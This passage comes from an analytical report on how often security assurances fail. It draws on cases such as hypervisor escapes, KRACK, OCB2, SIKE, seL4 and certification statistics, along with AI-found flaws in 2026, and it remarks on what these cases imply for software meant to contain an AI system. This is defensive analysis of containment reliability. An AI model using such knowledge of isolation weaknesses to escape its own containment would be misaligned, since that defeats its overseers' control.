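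The ages of the flaws are another reason for caution. VENOM was 11 years old when CrowdStrike found it, Januscape was 16, and the flaw on DigitalOcean's servers was nearly four. The hypervisors seemed secure throughout those years, although escape was already possible. In 2014 Wojtczuk advised people to keep using hypervisors anyway, because they seemed to be the best available way to isolate malicious code. That advice is still reasonable when the alternative is containers, and Vercel's bounty rules follow the same logic. But the blogger of 2007 was at least partly right about why so few people had escaped, and searching for flaws has become much easier since then.

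## Did mathematical proofs and numerical predictions do better?

Hypervisors still had serious flaws after years of testing and everyday use. Some designers offer a mathematical proof as stronger grounds for confidence, and others give a number, such as how many years an attack would take.

### What a proof establishes

A security proof establishes that a model of a system has a certain property, provided that certain assumptions are true. For example, a bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tries one every second needs up to 2 hours and 47 minutes to open it. This simple proof remains valid whatever happens to a real lock. But the model does not include bolt cutters, and a thief who can feel the dials click does not have to try every combination.

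Proofs in cryptography usually work by reduction. The designer shows that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method, with little extra work, to solve a mathematical problem such as factoring a very large number. If nobody can solve the problem, nobody can break the scheme. But nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and the evidence that they are is that many people have tried to solve them and failed.

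Formal verification, which Intel used on the design of SGX, can also cover a program's code. Someone writes a specification, an exact description of what the program should do, and proves that the code always follows it. The proof depends on assumptions about the hardware, the tools and any other software the program relies on.

### WPA2, OCB2 and SIKE

WPA2, for many years the main Wi-Fi security standard, had security proofs for both of its main parts. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that researchers had proved that this key stays secret and that the encryption using it is secure. By then, nobody had found an attack on the exchange in more than a decade, apart from guessing passwords.

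Vanhoef's attack, KRACK, became public in October 2017. WPA2 numbers each packet, and its encryption is safe only if no number is used twice with the same key. An attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which restarted the numbering. Both proofs remained correct, because KRACK does not reveal the key that the four messages produce, and the proof for the encryption had assumed that numbers never repeat. Neither model included the moment when a device installs the key.

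The verdict on the proofs is therefore "bypassed outside its claim". WPA2 was supposed to keep wireless traffic private, so its verdict is "broken within its claim".

The repair also took more than one attempt. Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens proposed countermeasures, found new variants in 2018 that got around them, and proposed better ones. Other researchers later built a model in which numbers can repeat. It reproduces the attacks when the countermeasures are missing, and they used it to prove that some of the countermeasures are enough to keep the keys secret. Such a model could have exposed the flaw in 2005, but its builders knew what to include because KRACK had already happened. The formal proof for the Swiss voting system had a similar gap, since it assumed that the shuffling step was sound, which turned out to be false.

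The security proof itself was wrong for OCB2, a 2004 method of encrypting messages that also lets the recipient detect tampering. ISO, the international standards body, adopted OCB2 in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) write that it was widely believed to be secure because of its proofs. They showed that an attacker who saw a single encrypted message and knew most of its contents could forge messages, and they confirmed this on the designers' reference code.

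The mistake was in how two pieces of the argument fitted together. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) explains that OCB2 relies on a component that is secure only under certain technical restrictions, which OCB2 does not always respect. The 2018 paper had said that messages at least stayed secret, but the 2019 paper showed how to break secrecy too. In January 2019 the ISO committee responsible announced a major weakness in the scheme. OCB2 counts as broken within its claim, which is embarrassing for the field because anyone could have checked the published proof during those 14 years. A computer check of every step would probably have caught the error.

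SIKE failed because it relied on a false assumption that a mathematical problem was hard. It was a candidate in NIST's competition for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. The problem was to find a hidden path between two mathematical curves, and cryptographers had studied it in this form since 2011. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published a solution in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*.

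SIKE's designers meant its smallest version to be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, which would take around 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion guesses a second. Castryck and Decru broke it in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Their main tool was a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE existed. With it, an attacker could exploit the extra information about the hidden path that SIKE's users had to publish. The more general problem, without that information, is still unsolved. The verdict is "broken within its claim".

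### Verified software

Programmers can make mistakes in places that a proof does not cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to act as one, and is notoriously hard to get right. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

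Eleven of the bugs were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, so the programmers had proved the wrong thing. The other two were in the verification tools, and one of them could make a tool accept an incorrect program. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered, although unverified distributed systems often have protocol mistakes.

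The 16 bugs are weaker evidence against formal verification than they may seem, because the proofs worked where they applied and the bugs were in a small amount of other code that testers could concentrate on. The researchers built a testing kit for that code that could detect 13 of the 16. Crashes in the shim still affect users, though.

The best-known success is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel from Australia. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof that all of the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behaved as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with a little over two to design and write the kernel. Through the proof, the team found 144 defects in the C code, after earlier testing had found 16.

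The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some low-level instructions and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors and added proofs that the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data. Those proofs do not cover leaks through timing, and they hold only for particular processors and settings. The claim would not cover an attack like Foreshadow, which used a fault in the processor. Nobody is known to have broken the properties the team proved, so the verdict is "held so far".

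A US military programme tested seL4 against attackers. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) in 2012 to see whether verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. One test vehicle was Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), in Quanta Magazine, reports that the programme's professional attackers could take over the original helicopter almost as easily as they could break into a home Wi-Fi network.

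Engineers then rebuilt parts of the software and used seL4 to keep the pieces isolated from each other, a task at which hypervisors have repeatedly failed. In the summer of 2015, the attackers had six weeks and started with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could not get from there to the flight controls.

One team's failed six-week attack would not be strong evidence that an ordinary product is secure. Here the failure agrees with a proof that rules out a whole class of flaws, and together they are much stronger evidence than either alone. Nobody can simply repeat the seL4 proof for the Linux kernel, which the cloud companies' hosts run, because the kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. Software meant to contain an AI system would face the same problem unless its designers kept the trusted part very small.

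### Predictions with numbers

A famous wrong estimate in cryptography concerns RSA, the method whose keys ROCA later weakened. In August 1977, Martin Gardner introduced RSA to readers of Scientific American with a $100 challenge to decrypt a message, which required factoring a 129-digit number now known as RSA-129. He reported an estimate by Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a number of roughly this size would take about 40 quadrillion years. Arjen Lenstra and three colleagues announced the answer in April 1994, after eight months of computation on about 1,600 computers lent by some 600 volunteers.

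Rivest's figure assumed the best method known and the fastest computers of 1977, so in a narrow sense it was not a forecast. But Gardner's headline described a cipher that would take "millions of years to break", and readers would have remembered that claim.

A far better estimate appeared only six months later. In their own paper on RSA, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978), Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gave a formula for the number of steps needed to factor a number *n*:

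steps ≈ exp(√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*))

For RSA-129 this comes to about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> steps. At a million steps a second, the speed they assumed, one computer would need about 19,000 years. The 1994 team estimated its total effort at about 5,000 years on a computer executing a million instructions a second. A step is not the same as an instruction, so the agreement is partly luck, but an error of about a factor of four is very good after 16 years. The amount of work needed was predictable, but it was much harder to foresee that hundreds of strangers would share it over the internet.

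The second prediction did allow for faster computers. In 1993 the US government wanted telephones to use Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency, and invited five outside experts to examine it. Their *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) compared it with DES, the standard cipher of the day. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than DES's. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, and the panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. It therefore predicted that trying every Skipjack key would, after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, cost as much as trying every DES key did in 1993.

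That takes the prediction to 2029, and it has held so far. The panel also saw no significant risk of a shortcut, and it was right, though evidently by a thin margin. Soon after the government published the cipher in 1998, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir found a shortcut against 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. It was barely faster than trying every key, and nobody has published a practical attack on all 32 rounds.

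Skipjack's users were less well protected than the figure of 36 years implies. The benchmark for that figure was DES, which was already weak. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a DES key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. NIST stopped approving Skipjack for new encryption after 2010. The cipher was also only one part of the chip that the government wanted in telephones. The chip was supposed to guarantee that officials with a warrant could listen in, but in 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat this feature without attacking the cipher.

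Designers of newer schemes routinely state how much computing an attack would need, which makes their claims easier to score. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was another candidate in NIST's search for post-quantum methods. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model developed and verified the result in about 60 hours. The estimated number of basic operations needed to attack HAWK-512 fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup>, a factor of about four trillion, but that is still far too many for anyone to carry out.

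According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, though Anthropic had told them about the attack in June.

| Claim | Figure given | Later finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 (1977) | About 40 quadrillion years | Factored in 1994, after 17 years | Broken within its claim, as the public heard it |
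| Skipjack (1993) | 36 years until a search is as hard as DES was in 1993 | No practical attack published | Held so far |
| SIKE, smallest version | As hard as guessing a 128-bit key | About an hour on one processor core (2022) | Broken within its claim |
| HAWK-512 | 2<sup>150</sup> operations | 2<sup>108</sup> operations (2026) | Numerical claim broken, attack still impractical |
| HAWK-1024 | 2<sup>288</sup> operations | 2<sup>182</sup> operations (2026) | Numerical claim broken, attack still impractical |

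The errors all overestimated how hard an attack would be, because each estimate gave the effort required by the best known attack, and a new discovery can only lower that figure. A designer who wants to state a real probability of a break also has to allow for attacks that nobody has found yet. The Skipjack panel did so in words but did not give a number.

### The lattice results of November 2026

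Anthropic's next results concerned methods already in use. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. Describing a general lattice in *d* dimensions takes about *d*<sup>2</sup> numbers, so the keys are large. Designers therefore prefer structured lattices, whose symmetries allow a much shorter description, but an attacker may be able to use those symmetries too.

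The US government was confident enough in structured lattices to build its standards on them. When NIST (2024) published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, it encouraged administrators to start switching as soon as possible. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) still described the standards to which products must move as "quantum-resistant". By then ML-KEM was protecting about 70% of the browser traffic that reached the internet company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

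Individual cryptographers had been more careful. In February 2023, someone asked on a post-quantum cryptography forum whether AI might break the new methods. Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, replied that designers only hope that an attack needs at least a certain amount of effort, and that "We've been wrong in the past" because certain tricks weren't known. He added that some problems may not have a much faster solution, in which case even a future AI would make no difference.

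On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of Claude. Three support the security of lattice cryptography. The fourth gives a new quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows far more slowly than exponentially. Suppose one attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and another takes *n*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of the structure. Increasing *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the first from 2<sup>1,024</sup> to 2<sup>2,048</sup> steps, but the second only from 2<sup>100</sup> to 2<sup>121</sup>. These figures illustrate only the growth, and the real algorithm has enormous additional overhead.

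The standards survived because the new attack requires so much computation. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best older attacks do. Breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations.

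The attack is also poorly suited to the way the standards increase security. A structured lattice consists of several blocks, and the algorithm's advantage appears as each block gets larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and add blocks for higher security. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's explanation that the computation required rises exponentially with the number of blocks, so much depends on whether someone can reduce that growth.

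In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the structured lattice problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. This is compatible with CIRG's verdict, because he was writing about the problems in general and CIRG about the sizes in use. Anthropic said that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai also quotes. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) told organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, since changing keys in a hurry could do more harm than waiting.

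NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards." The agency has good grounds for that today, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA get the verdict "held so far". But NIST gave no probability or time period, so its statement will be hard to score. CIRG's assessment is more useful because it includes a lower bound on the resources the attack needs and a prediction that researchers will improve the attack in the near future. CIRG left open whether this will ever threaten the standards. The panel still advised organisations to continue the transition, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

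The older encryption systems also came into doubt in early December. On December 2 US officials disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, although *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the officials as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and said that the post-quantum standards do not share them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. As of December 5, neither the companies nor the government had named the affected systems, so outsiders cannot yet say which assurances have failed.

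## How often do assurances fail, and what do the failures share?

The table brings together the main cases so far and adds a few from the literature on certification. The first 19 rows give a year for both the claim and the breach, and run from the shortest gap to the longest. The next rows cover breaches whose original claim has no exact date, followed by three systems that have held. Where a product has many certificates, the claim is dated by the earliest relevant one known, except for NXP's chip, which is dated by its last. The gap for SIKE is measured from 2011, when cryptographers began to study the problem behind it.

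| System (breach) | Who vouched for it | Claim | Breach | Verdict | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel sandbox (PwnEscape) | Vercel | 2026 | 2026 | Broken within its claim | No |
| Diebold AccuVote-TS | Diebold, Maryland | 2003 | 2004 | Broken within its claim | No |
| STMicroelectronics TPM (TPM-FAIL) | ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency | 2018 | 2019 | Broken within its claim | No |
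| AMD SEV (SEVered) | AMD | 2016 | 2018 | Broken within its claim | No |
| Intel SGX (Foreshadow) | Intel | 2015 | 2018 | Broken within its claim | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP (CacheWarp) | AMD | 2020 | 2023 | Broken within its claim | No |
| Older Swiss Post voting system | Swiss Post | 2016 | 2019 | Broken within its claim | No |
| Intel SGX on servers (WireTap and others) | Intel | 2021 | 2025 | Bypassed outside its claim | No |
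| AMD memory encryption (TEE.fail) | AMD | 2021 | 2025 | Broken within its claim, on AMD's 2021 wording | No |
| HAWK | Its designers | 2022 | 2026 | Numerical claim broken | No |
| Infineon RSA library (ROCA) | Infineon, BSI | 2012 | 2017 | Broken within its claim | No |
| seL4 isolation proof (Spectre) | Its developers | 2013 | 2018 | Bypassed outside its claim | No |
| NXP P5x chip (Titan key) | NXP, national certifiers | 2015 | 2021 | Broken within its claim, probably after it lapsed | No |
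| Athena IDProtect smartcard (Minerva) | ANSSI | 2012 | 2019 | Probably broken within its claim | No |
| SIKE | Its designers | 2011 | 2022 | Broken within its claim | No |
| WPA2 (KRACK) | Its designers, published proofs | 2005 | 2017 | Broken within its claim | No |
| Infineon signature library (EUCLEAK) | Infineon, BSI | 2010 | 2024 | Broken within its claim | No |
| OCB2 | Its designers, later ISO | 2004 | 2018 | Broken within its claim | No |
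| RSA-129 | Rivest | 1977 | 1994 | Broken within its claim, as the public heard it | No |
| IBM 4758 security module | FIPS 140 scheme | Before 2001 | 2001 | Bypassed outside its claim | No |
| Three Californian voting systems | State of California | Before 2007 | 2007 | Broken within its claim | No |
| Ingenico i3300 card terminal | APACS | Before 2008 | 2008 | Broken within its claim | Yes |
| New Swiss Post voting system | Swiss Post, Scytl | Before 2019 | 2019 | Broken within its claim | Not yet in use |
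| Estonian identity cards (keys made outside the chip) | The manufacturer | Undated | 2018 | Not deployed as assured | No |
| QEMU (VENOM) | Its developers | Undated | 2015 | Broken within its claim | No |
| KVM | Its developers | Undated | 2021, 2026 | Broken within its claim | No |
| VMware ESXi | VMware | Undated | 2025 | Broken within its claim | Yes |
| Skipjack | Five outside experts | 1993 | None | Held so far | |
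| seL4 code proof | Its developers | 2009 | None | Held so far | |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | NIST | 2024 | None | Held so far | |

The time from assurance to failure ranged from less than a year to 17 years, with a median of four. Twelve of the 19 dated assurances failed within five years, the usual validity period of a Common Criteria certificate. All five that lasted 11 years or more were cryptographic schemes or code. Enclaves were broken within two to four years, perhaps because many academics attacked them as soon as they went on sale, while hardly anyone reread the proof of the encryption scheme OCB2.

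By the verdicts in this report, 22 of the 27 breached systems failed against an attack that the assurance covered, and only three failed against one outside the maker's threat model, although makers often give that explanation. Only two of the systems have known victims.

### Why nobody can read a failure rate off the table

Breaches enter the record because somebody publishes them. Nobody writes a conference paper about a product that resists attack for ten years, and a team that tries for months and gives up usually doesn't publish either. Roche closed his project on Infineon's chips in 2023 without a working attack, and EUCLEAK is in the table only because he later reopened it.

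Suppose companies sell 1,000 certified products, researchers seriously attack 50 of them, and 25 break. A list of published breaches would show 25 failures and no successes. The failure rate is 50% among the attacked products and 2.5% among all products, but the second figure is low mainly because nobody seriously attacked the other 950. A buyer who expects a determined attacker should care more about the first figure, though it may overstate the risk because researchers tend to pick targets they expect to break.

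Famous products also attract more attackers. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, argues that security depends on incentives, so a system that nobody has reason to attack only appears secure. He adds that the number of known flaws may reflect how critical a product is more than how insecure it is. For several years, hackers broke Apple's restrictions on each new iPhone within a few weeks, because there was a large market for the tools. Apple kept adding defences, and in 2022 two researchers who had just broken the restrictions again told beginners that it was "already too late" to learn. By then the iPhone had a long list of breaches, but it was probably much harder to break than many phones with a short list.

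The median of four years is not a forecast of how long a new product's assurance will hold, because the table includes only claims that have already failed. A claim made in 2021 is in the table only if it failed within five years. If it fails in 2035 instead, adding it will raise the median.

### Counting certificates instead of cases

A better method is to start with every certificate and look for the broken ones. The sec-certs project at Masaryk University, whose researchers also worked on ROCA, automates this. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, of which 1,631 were still active. The project's software looked for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, a register of publicly known flaws, each with a CVE number, by comparing the vendor, name and version listed there with the certificate's title. Two of the researchers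 checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of the matches correct.

The software found at least one known flaw for 362 certificates, or 6.8%. The share was 5.4% for active certificates and 7.4% for archived ones. These products had 3,114 flaws in total, 59% of which became public after certification. The other 41% were public before certification, though some products may have contained fixes that the documents do not mention.

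The true share of certified products with flaws is probably higher than 6.8%. Smartcards make up about a third of all certificates, but their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The search found only 23 affected smartcard certificates, all because of ROCA or the Titan attack, and the researchers left smartcards out of the main analysis. Removing them from the total as well would raise the share to roughly a tenth. The software also found a matching database entry for only 684 certificates. More than half of those had a known flaw, but that share is too high as an estimate for all certified products, since a product often gets an entry only when somebody reports a flaw in it.

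However, the 6.8% could overstate how often assurances were broken. The software counted every flaw, including any outside the part of the product that the laboratory had examined, because it had no way to separate them. Many flaws also never lead to a breach. Janovsky and colleagues call their count a lower bound, which is fair for flaws but not necessarily for broken assurances.

Products with higher assurance levels did not have fewer flaws. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite. The correlation between assurance level and number of flaws was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Between assurance level and the average severity of the flaws it was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have less serious flaws. The correlation for the vulnerability-analysis level, AVA_VAN, was slightly stronger, at −0.34.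 The researchers call these relationships strong, but "moderate" would be more accurate. Part of the effect may come from the vendors, since a company that pays for a strict evaluation may write more careful code anyway.

There is no comparable figure for FIPS 140. The project also collects FIPS 140 certificates, and by October 2025 it held 5,049 of them and 6,446 Common Criteria certificates (Ukrop and Peňáz, 2025, *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications*). But Janovsky (2024), in *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates*, listed matching modules to known flaws among the things the project was "failing at". In one example, the chip in the TPM-FAIL report and the chip on the certificate had the same name but different firmware.

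Even if certificates and flaws were matched perfectly, it would be unclear how to count failures. The software linked ROCA directly to 16 certificates, and another 119 certificates refer to those 16. ROCA was one mistake in one library, so it could count as one failure or as more than a hundred. Every certificate matters when estimating the chance that a particular card is affected. But an estimate of how often evaluators miss a serious flaw should count ROCA once, or perhaps once for each evaluation that examined the library afresh.

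Such clusters are common. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced which certified products rely on others and found that about a dozen chips underlie more than 10% of all certified products. The most relied-on chip was an Infineon model with the ROCA library, and 77 other certificates depended on it directly or indirectly. These chips generally hold high assurance levels, which is sensible, but a fault in one would compromise many products at once.

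### What the failures share

The narrowest threat models exclude the most important risks. Banks guarded their keys with the IBM 4758, a small tamper-resistant computer that reached level 4, the top grade of FIPS 140. Murdoch and colleagues explain that the evaluation covered the hardware and core software, but not the IBM program that enforced the banks' own rules, such as the rule that no single employee could learn an important key. In 2001 researchers found a way to extract keys through that program, without having to get past the physical protections of mesh, epoxy and sensors. An extreme example is a network camera that holds a Common Criteria certificate on the assumption that no attacker can connect a device to its local network.

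The Ware report warned about this kind of failure in 1970. It expressed doubt that tests could establish a reliable boundary between the certified and uncertified parts of a system, and advised more caution for more sensitive information. No general method yet exists for reasoning about systems that mix the two. The Athena IDProtect smartcard probably failed in a similar way. It was built on a certified toolbox with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and seems to have used the fast set, which had no protection against side-channel attacks.

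Checklists direct attention to what is easy to check. The only sign of code review in Diebold's log concerned a rule about programming style. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes a 1999 protection profile for cash machines that "elected not to include any security policy", and smartcard profiles that emphasise keeping the chip's design confidential, although most real attacks used probing or power analysis and did not need the design.

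The third cause is that vendors choose and pay the laboratories, whereas Ware wanted inspectors to act for the authority responsible for the system. Under today's schemes, vendors can look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions, and laboratories with high standards complain to Murdoch and his colleagues that they are losing business. A careless laboratory can in theory lose its licence, but the researchers know of no case where this has happened. The threat was even weaker for the laboratory that tested the Ingenico i3300, the card terminal that criminals were tapping, because the public could not find out which laboratory it was.

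But vendors paying their evaluators cannot explain every failure. Anderson writes that Germany has a reputation for making certification almost impossibly difficult, while Spain and Hungary let laboratories go easy on vendors. Yet Germany's BSI issued many of the certificates for Infineon's flawed library, so strict evaluators can miss serious flaws too.

Secrecy means fewer people look for flaws. Outsiders found the flaws in Diebold's machines and the new Swiss voting system only once they could read the code. Böhme argues that hiding a design favours attackers, because a determined attacker will study it anyway while honest researchers have less reason to. But openness helps only if someone competent checks the work, and the mistake in OCB2's proof went unnoticed for a long time.

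Products also change after evaluation. Intel dropped an important protection when it moved enclaves to large servers, and a 2022 security fix introduced the KVM flaw that exposed DigitalOcean's memory. Certification slows updates because any significant change needs another formal evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 official updates to certified products and found one that fixed three flaws three years after certification, though all three had been public before the product was first certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the manual to ensure it stayed switched off.

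Attacks improve even when the product stays the same, as the falling cost of physical attacks on enclaves showed. Anderson notes that some bank vaults are certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but a modern angle grinder can open them in much less time. He adds that insurance laboratories in Germany have been willing to withdraw certificates as attacks got better, while American ones seem reluctant.

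Ware recommended recertifying systems periodically, and Murdoch and colleagues would also require it whenever criminals become more capable. Some schemes have such a rule. Germany and the Netherlands require the oldest component in a layered smartcard product to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1% of the Dutch certificates they examined and 23% of the German ones relied on a component evaluated more than 18 months earlier, although some reassessments may not have been published.

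The Ware report also assumed that one department would own the system, run it and bear the losses. With bank cards, the losses often fall on customers who had no say in the certification. Murdoch and colleagues describe card fraud disputes in which banks cite certification as evidence against the customer but withhold the report behind it, so the customer's experts cannot check what the evaluators left out.

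### Böhme's nine reasons

More generally, Böhme gives nine reasons why nobody can guarantee the security of a large software system. Two concern the definition of "secure". Designers may not know every property that a system needs, or may fail to define one exactly. For example, Google released a phone tool for cropping pictures in 2018. Nobody had thought to require that it remove the cropped part from the file, and in 2023 researchers found that the part was still there.

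Four more concern reasoning: every analysis makes assumptions, leaves out detail, and usually covers only some of the ways a program can run, and some questions about programs have no general method of solution. Böhme cites a study by Bognar and colleagues that identified nine assumptions behind the formal security proofs of two enclave designs and showed how an attacker could exploit each one. He also cites Spectre, a processor flaw related to Foreshadow, as violating seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. This report classes it as a bypass instead, because the proof did not cover leaks through timing. Böhme would call this an example of a property that nobody knew to include.

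The last three reasons are about people. Every check relies on tools and suppliers that someone else has to check, security competes with goals such as speed and price, and flaws stay hidden until someone has an incentive to find them.

Böhme concludes from this that people must generally assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system. His argument rules out certainty that such a system is secure, but it gives no probability of a breach, and a flawed system may still go unbreached for its whole working life. The argument is also weaker for small systems such as seL4, which he counts among the most secure ever built. He advises treating each breach as a counterexample and repairing both the product and the method that missed the flaw. The Swiss authorities did something like this with online voting after 2019.

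### What certification still achieves

The best argument for certification is that it makes whatever it covers harder to attack. The IBM 4758's attackers went through the uncertified program and left the certified hardware alone. The researchers who broke the Titan key considered a direct attack on such a chip very hard, so they first practised on a smartcard that ran similar code and that they could control. Attackers tend to choose the easiest target, so even imperfect protection can send them elsewhere.

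Certification can also change the product. Janovsky and colleagues observe that some certified products contain safeguards that their uncertified counterparts lack, and the link between strict evaluation and less severe flaws is consistent with this. The published references between certificates also help owners trace a flaw. Using the certification documents and the sec-certs software, the researchers found six certificates with the firmware versions affected by TPM-FAIL, while the original TPM-FAIL paper had reported one.

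The evidence that certification removes common flaws is weaker. In the 2023 study, the most frequent weakness was the buffer overflow, a well-known error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The mix of weaknesses closely resembled that of open-source projects. Certified products could still have fewer flaws of each kind, but testing that would require comparing them with similar uncertified products that had been attacked as much.

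### Are the older rates too low?

All these counts depend on how hard people have searched, and in 2026 AI made searching much easier. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted flaws rated high or critical from 21 established organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the monthly record was about 490. The monthly count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, five times the old record. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published flaws of all kinds for the year by November 13, against about 48,000 in all of 2025.

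Individual products show the same jump. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Firefox's maker, Mozilla, as saying it fixed 22 security flaws found with an earlier Anthropic model and then 271 found with an early version of Mythos. Cyber Daily (2026) reports 378 published flaws in Google's Chrome by mid-May, compared with 194 in all of 2025. VulnCheck puts the yearly growth in published flaws at 181% for VMware's products, which include the hypervisor that ransomware groups attacked.

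Forecasters did not expect such a steep rise. In February FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, predicted about 59,400 flaws for the year, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In June it raised the central estimate to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026). At the average pace up to mid-November, the year would end at around 115,000, far above both central estimates but just inside February's range. That range showed users that such a total was possible, which a single figure would not have done.

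More published flaws do not necessarily mean less secure software. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all the excess up to April to two organisations that had greatly increased their reporting. Epoch AI also warns that people may have become more interested in looking for flaws. Trend Micro (2026) found that the share of flaws rated critical roughly halved as the total grew, which suggests that many of the additional flaws are minor. However, it is hard to dismiss the whole rise in this way, because Epoch's narrower count leaves out minor flaws and less established sources.

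The harm seems to be growing too. VulnCheck finds that attackers use a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%. At that rate, if the total number of flaws doubles, so does the number attackers use. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google's security researchers found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine.

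Public counts of software flaws may still lag well behind discovery. Anthropic says Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with AI, has identified more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws. By November 9, VulnCheck could credit the company with only 442 published flaws. Some of the others may have been published without crediting Anthropic, but many have probably not been fixed yet.

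Most of the flaws that AI found in 2026 were already in the software, so the older counts missed them. Failure rates from before 2026 are therefore too low for an attacker with today's tools. It is unclear by how much, because Epoch's factor of five comes from ordinary software and may not apply to a smartcard that an attacker has to open in a laboratory. AI also helps defenders find flaws, and Firefox now has 271 fewer than it would otherwise have had. Products that cannot receive updates don't benefit from this, so the older rates are best treated as a minimum for them.

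## How low a probability of breach can the evidence support?

Past breaches give a rough starting estimate of the probability that a new system will be breached, but designers often want to claim a much lower figure, such as one in a million. A figure that low has to come from tests of the system itself or from an argument about its design.

### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it survives *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

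(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

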